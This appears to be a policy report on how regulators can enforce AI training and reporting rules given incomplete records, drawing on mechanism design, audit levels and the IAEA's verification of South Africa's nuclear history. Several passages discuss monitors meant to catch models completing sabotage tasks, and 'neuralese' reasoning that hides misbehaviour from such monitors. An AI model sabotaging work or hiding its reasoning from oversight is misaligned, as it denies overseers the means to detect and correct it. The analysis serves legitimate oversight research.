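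A single test log can prove that a developer broke the reporting rule, but the developer can't prove that it obeyed by producing more logs, because there could always be another it hasn't disclosed. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who can prove to a court that he found a rare coin by showing it, but can't prove that he didn't find one, because the court can't search every place where he might have hidden it.

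With a rule about the present, the overseer can run the test instead of searching for old evidence. But it learns less, because a model that passes today may have had dangerous predecessors that staff used for months. In the numerical example, an overseer that tests only at the second stage can restrict that stage, but the developer keeps the 10 it earned in the first.

The test is also limited by the overseer's access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, and that they tend to get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access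 without defining it. The paper proposes three levels of access, and only the highest lets evaluators fine-tune the model. An overseer without that level of access can't use retraining to look for a latent capability, so it could enforce the rule exactly as written and still miss a capability the rule was meant to catch.

### Banning a training practice

A public debate about how to ban certain training methods shows why the choice of rule matters. The debate concerns two practices that could make a model's written reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. One is penalising the model during training for what it writes, as Google did by accident. The other is "neuralese", in which a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of words.

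The opening post of an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, proposes judging the result instead of banning either practice. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers have tried hard to bring out its best performance. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice. If neuralese is harmless, models that use it will pass. If a model fails, the company can improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to read.

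One critic in the discussion replied that the test would come too late. By then the company has spent heavily on the model and wants to use it, so with every new model its staff will argue about how much elicitation is fair. Retraining is expensive, so the company would probably just fine-tune the model a little to repair the score. The tests also cover only a few behaviours that people already know to look for. And neuralese might improve models' hidden reasoning so gradually that no single test result looks alarming until the company depends on the method. The reply was that a company will give up a practice more readily once it has clear evidence of harm.

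When part of the training history is missing, enforcement depends on whether the finished model would show a violation. A ban on neuralese restricts how developers build models, yet an overseer could enforce much of it by inspecting the current model's code and weights. One participant points out that the most worrying architectures can be defined mathematically. To enforce a ban on penalising written reasoning, the overseer would need the training record or a witness, because two models with the same architecture can differ only in how their developers trained them.

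The critic also suggests a compromise in which companies disclose how easy their internal models are to monitor, without having to reach a pass mark, and a third party approves the method and sees the full results. Staff would then have less reason to fight over a borderline score, but they would still have some, because a developer that reports a poor score has to worry about how the overseer will respond.

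### What the current weights reveal about the past

High persistence helps an overseer that arrives late. If 30 of 100 models had the network-breaking capability in the first stage and persistence is 0.9, 27 of them still have it in the second. An overseer that saw nothing of the first stage can look for the capability in those 27, using the retraining and elicitation methods that recover suppressed abilities. After five more stages, about 16 would still have it.

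Finding the capability is enough to justify restricting the model, but it doesn't show that the developer hid anything. Suppose that none of the 100 developers reported a capability in the first stage, and that 7 of the 70 models without it acquired it during the second. The overseer then finds the capability in 34 models, of which 27, or 79%, already had it in the first stage. If the developers' own first-stage tests would have caught it in 80% of those 27 models, about 22 of the 34 developers knew. An overseer that fined all 34 for concealment would punish about 12 that had nothing to report.

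A rule could require developers to keep at least one checkpoint from every training stage and send the overseer its hash at the time. The overseer could then answer some questions about the past by testing the old checkpoint, even years later and with methods that didn't exist when the developer saved it. Storage is cheap, since ten copies of a model with 405 billion weights take about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. But the tests would show only what the model could do, not what the developer knew. If it takes a newly invented method to bring out a capability, the developer may honestly not have known about it.

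The weights also contain some evidence of their origin. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting weights don't match. An overseer can therefore often tell by comparing weights whether a new model descends from an old checkpoint, which helps it judge how far to trust earlier test results. Evidence about the order of training is weaker. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test works best on examples that a model has just seen, so an overseer might be able to detect material that a developer added near the end. This evidence is probably weakest for the earliest stages, which an overseer that arrives late knows least about. It also covers only training data, not which tests the developer ran.

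### When a missing record counts against the developer

Courts sometimes assume the worst about a party that has lost or destroyed evidence. An overseer could do the same when a developer's training history has gaps. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often honest developers have gaps too.

Suppose that developers with dangerous models always leave a gap, and that developers with safe models do so with probability h, for example because a disk failed or nobody thought the files were worth keeping. After finding a gap, the overseer can reason as it did about silent developers, so its estimate that the model is dangerous is

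0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7h).

| Chance that a safe developer has a gap (h) | Safe developers with a gap, out of 70 | Overseer's estimate after a gap | Does it restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 28 | 0.52 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0.46 | No |
| 1 | 70 | 0.30 | No |

The rule stops working when h exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. For a model trained before anyone had to keep records, h may be close to 1, and a gap then reveals almost nothing. Requiring developers to keep specified records lowers h, which makes the rule usable. This requirement works best if it covers a short list of files that software saves automatically, because honest developers will often fail to keep everything if required to.

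The overseer could also fine a developer for the gap itself, without deciding what the missing record would have shown. To deter developers from destroying records, the fine must be at least as large as the benefit of doing so. If hiding the capability is worth 19 and destroying the record ensures that nobody finds out, a fine of 19 is just enough, because the gap is always visible. That fine would cost honest developers an average of 0.95 at h = 0.05 and 9.5 at h = 0.5, which is nearly as much as an unrestricted stage is worth.

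Developers with dangerous models will try not to leave a gap, however. They can falsify the record, or run the incriminating test on a computer that the record doesn't cover. Suppose only 12 of the 30 leave a gap and h is 0.05. A gap still raises the overseer's estimate from 0.3 to 0.77. But 18 dangerous models and 66 or 67 safe ones have records that look complete, so a complete record lowers the estimate only to 0.21. If developers with dangerous models always left a gap, a complete record would lower it to zero. A rule against gaps therefore needs some way to check whether the records are true.

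### Which false reports an overseer can rule out

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied people whose true situation limits the lies they can tell. For example, a developer can't demonstrate a break-in that its model can't perform. Record-keeping duties rule out more lies. A developer that has registered a test in advance can't later claim it never planned one.

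In ordinary mechanism design, a rule-maker never needs to consider rules under which people lie, because some rule that makes honesty their best choice always does just as well. Economists call this the revelation principle. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds under limits on which lies people can tell. If a developer in situation A can pass for one in B, and a developer in B can pass for one in C, then the developer in A must also be able to pass for one in C. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls this requirement the "Nested Range Condition".

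The condition holds when developers can withhold test results but can't forge them. For example, a developer with ten bad results can pretend to have five, a developer with five can pretend to have none, and the developer with ten can also pretend to have none. Bull and Watson argue that an equivalent condition is common in practice and holds whenever people can present any combination of the documents they possess.

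A rule that makes every developer report honestly can fail when the overseer relies on imprecise measurements. Suppose training runs of up to 110 units of computation are allowed, and developers can understate their use by up to 10 units without detection. If the overseer approves every report of 110 or less, a developer that used 120 can get approval by reporting 110. If it approves only reports of 100 or less, that developer can't report a low enough number, but one that used 110 has to lie to get approval. No rule that makes everyone report honestly can separate these two developers, so the overseer does better with a rule that allows for a little cheating, much as a speed limit can allow for drivers who go slightly over it.

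Such rules are hard to design. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast when there are many possible situations. This holds even if the rule-maker has only two options and everyone wants the same one, as with an overseer that either restricts a model or leaves it alone. Precise measurement therefore keeps the rules simple, in addition to helping catch individual liars.

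A training history is usually too large for a developer to hand over or for an overseer to read. Bull and Watson show that when people can't present all their evidence at once, the order of events matters and a three-step procedure is enough. People first make their claims in private, the authority replies to each of them, and people then produce evidence. In AI training, the developer would report all its test results, the overseer would choose which to check, and the developer would supply the checkpoints and logs for those.

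Carroll and Egorov study a similar problem, in which someone can verify only one part of a report but can choose which part after hearing it. They compare this to a prosecutor who can corroborate only some of a defendant's claims. Suppose a developer reports 20 test results, one of them false, and the overseer can rerun only four. If the overseer chooses at random, it has a 20% chance of catching the false one. If eight results look suspiciously low for a model of that size and the false one is among them, choosing four of those eight raises the chance to 50%. If the developer knew in advance which four the overseer would rerun, the chance would be zero. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran laboratory experiments in which the receiver of a two-part message could have at most one part verified, and found that even this limited evidence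 helped the receiver.

### Evidence that the developer's records don't contain

Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer has declared. Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Suppose a developer's chips could supply 1,000 units of computation in a year, and its declared work accounts for 970. If pre-training a large model takes 300 units, the missing 30 are too few to pre-train one in secret. But if a fine-tuning run takes 3 units and a capability test takes 0.03, the same 30 units are enough for ten fine-tuning runs or a thousand tests. An overseer can therefore use compute accounting to detect a large model trained in secret, but it is nearly useless for detecting secret test results.

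Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries can't yet verify one another's compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility that both sides had inspected. In making their estimate, they assume that states use the same chips for military secrets and can spread training across many small sites. A regulator should have an easier task with a company in its own jurisdiction, since it can legally demand the company's electricity bills and purchase records.

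People are a better source of evidence about hidden tests, because somebody ran the test and somebody read the result. If n employees know about a concealed finding and each has an independent probability w of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

If 20 employees know that a report is missing and each has a 2% chance of telling the overseer, the chance that at least one does is 0.33, which is better than the audit in the numerical example. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 0.64. But a developer can reduce this risk by telling fewer people. If only five know, the overall chance at 2% each is about 0.10. Employees' decisions also aren't independent, since they hold shares in the same company and may all believe its success matters more than one missing report.

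A whistleblower can supply evidence of what the developer knew and when, which the weights can't show. The weights can help confirm the whistleblower's account. If an employee alleges that a checkpoint broke into a network in March, the overseer can test that checkpoint, or a descendant of it, for that ability. This makes false accusations less dangerous to honest developers, though testing won't help if the developer has deleted the checkpoint and later training has removed the capability.

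### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. Its readiness dates are estimates from January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can still miss | When it might be feasible | Rough cost |
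|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of querying several versions of a model; limited company documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed training; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training; long-running concealment; problems in areas they didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
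| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to all models, relevant staff and internal safety communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware and unannounced visits | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; compromised chip supply | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |

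An AAL-1 audit suits a rule about a model's current capabilities if the test is simple. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for such an audit, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 audit can also catch a developer that publishes only its favourable results, because the auditors rerun a sample of its internal tests and compare its written policies with what staff say happens. Both levels assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditors, so neither can enforce a duty to report every dangerous finding if the developer is determined to break it.

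That duty needs something like AAL-3, in which auditors are in effect resident evaluators. They stay with the company for years, review major decisions as the company makes them and see internal messages about safety, so they don't have to reconstruct the history later. If their presence raised the chance of discovering a concealed capability during the first stage from 0.2 to 0.6, the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from 86 to about 23. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of the revenue at which the US state laws begin to apply in full, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

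Money is therefore not the main obstacle. Auditors who spend years inside one company may come to depend on it or sympathise with it. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues would require several auditors, none of which relies on a single client for its income, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. At AAL-4, they would also reward whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, and recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 need not include any testing of models, so in that respect they could fall short even of AAL-1.

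### South Africa's missing nuclear history

Inspectors have tried to check whether a secretive organisation's account of its past was complete. South Africa built six nuclear devices, then decided to dismantle them and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By September 6, 1991, it had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned it to the state's civilian nuclear corporation. Ten days later it signed an agreement that opened its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inventory it then submitted did not mention the weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

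The IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the inventory was complete. The agency's report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), describes a method much like compute accounting. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and a leftover with little of it, so the amount of uranium-235 going in should equal the total in the two outputs. Inspectors calculated this balance over the life of two plants and compared it with operating records and electricity use. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many from the mid-1970s had "fortunately" survived.

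The uranium-235 didn't balance at either plant. The inspectors thought this might be because the operators had seen little value in the leftover uranium and hadn't measured it carefully. They also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. In September 1992, the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

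Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. Officials had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before. Vastrap turned out to have two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for underground tests. But the agency's conclusion about the uranium held up. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further work on thousands of operating records had explained much of the discrepancy at the plant that made the weapons-grade uranium, and that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. An overseer that had treated the discrepancy as a sign of a weapons programme would have been right that one had existed, even though much of the discrepancy had another explanation.

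The inspectors had thus established fairly well what material South Africa possessed, but had failed to discover what it had been for. They learned the history because the government chose to reveal it. They could then check much of the government's account by comparing serial numbers on surviving parts with construction logs, auditing transfers of uranium and interviewing the people who had run the programme. Some of the history could not be recovered, because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices or documented the dismantling of the first device.

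In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020), a weapons engineer on the inspection team, describes how inspectors used physical evidence and interviews together. They collected a metal fragment at a little-known explosives site and were surprised to find traces of weapons-grade uranium on it. They questioned the staff without revealing this, and the staff explained that they had made the metal parts on the same lathes as the weapons' uranium parts, which accounted for the traces. An AI overseer could likewise ask a developer's staff about a checkpoint before revealing what its own tests had found.

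The agency did less well with its own records. It kept its detailed findings locked up and shared them with no member state. By 2004 it could find almost none of them, and in 2009 a file clerk destroyed some that had resurfaced. Illinois's audit law risks a similar loss by letting developers forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. But preserving everything is also dangerous. The inspectors advised South Africa to destroy its remaining archive after three months, because weapon designs are hazardous to keep. An overseer would face the same dilemma with a detailed log of how a model helped to design a pathogen.

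The precedent is more encouraging for overseeing cooperative developers than for overseeing others. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, whereas an AI developer that hides a capability usually wants to keep using the model. Inspectors can also measure uranium decades later, but a finished computation leaves no material to measure. The process was also slow. The agency returned for a special round of inspections in 2004 and didn't formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear activities were peaceful. Kelley still disputes South Africa's account of when it completed most of the weapons. Look-back liability depends on this kind of timing, because the overseer has to show what a developer knew at a particular time.

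### Which obligations an overseer could enforce today

| Obligation | Evidence the overseer needs | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|
| The current checkpoint must pass a specified test | The checkpoint, a version without safeguards, permission to retrain it, and enough time | Yes, where the law grants this access, though a pass is weaker evidence than a failure |
| The model must not use a banned architecture | The code and weights of the model in use | Yes, if the ban defines the architecture precisely |
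| Keep a checkpoint and the test logs from every stage | Hashes sent at the time, and the files on request | Technically yes, but the US state laws don't require it |
| Run a specified test at every stage and report the result | A schedule of stages, a result for each, and reruns of a sample | Yes for declared models, if the law specifies the test |
| Carry out no large undeclared training run | An account of all the developer's computing | Not reliably; perhaps within a few years |
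| Don't train on forbidden data or penalise written reasoning | A sealed training record and random replay | Only in part; short additions and unrecorded runs can escape |
| Report every dangerous finding, including accidental ones | Internal messages, staff testimony and resident evaluators | Only when a document or witness comes to light |
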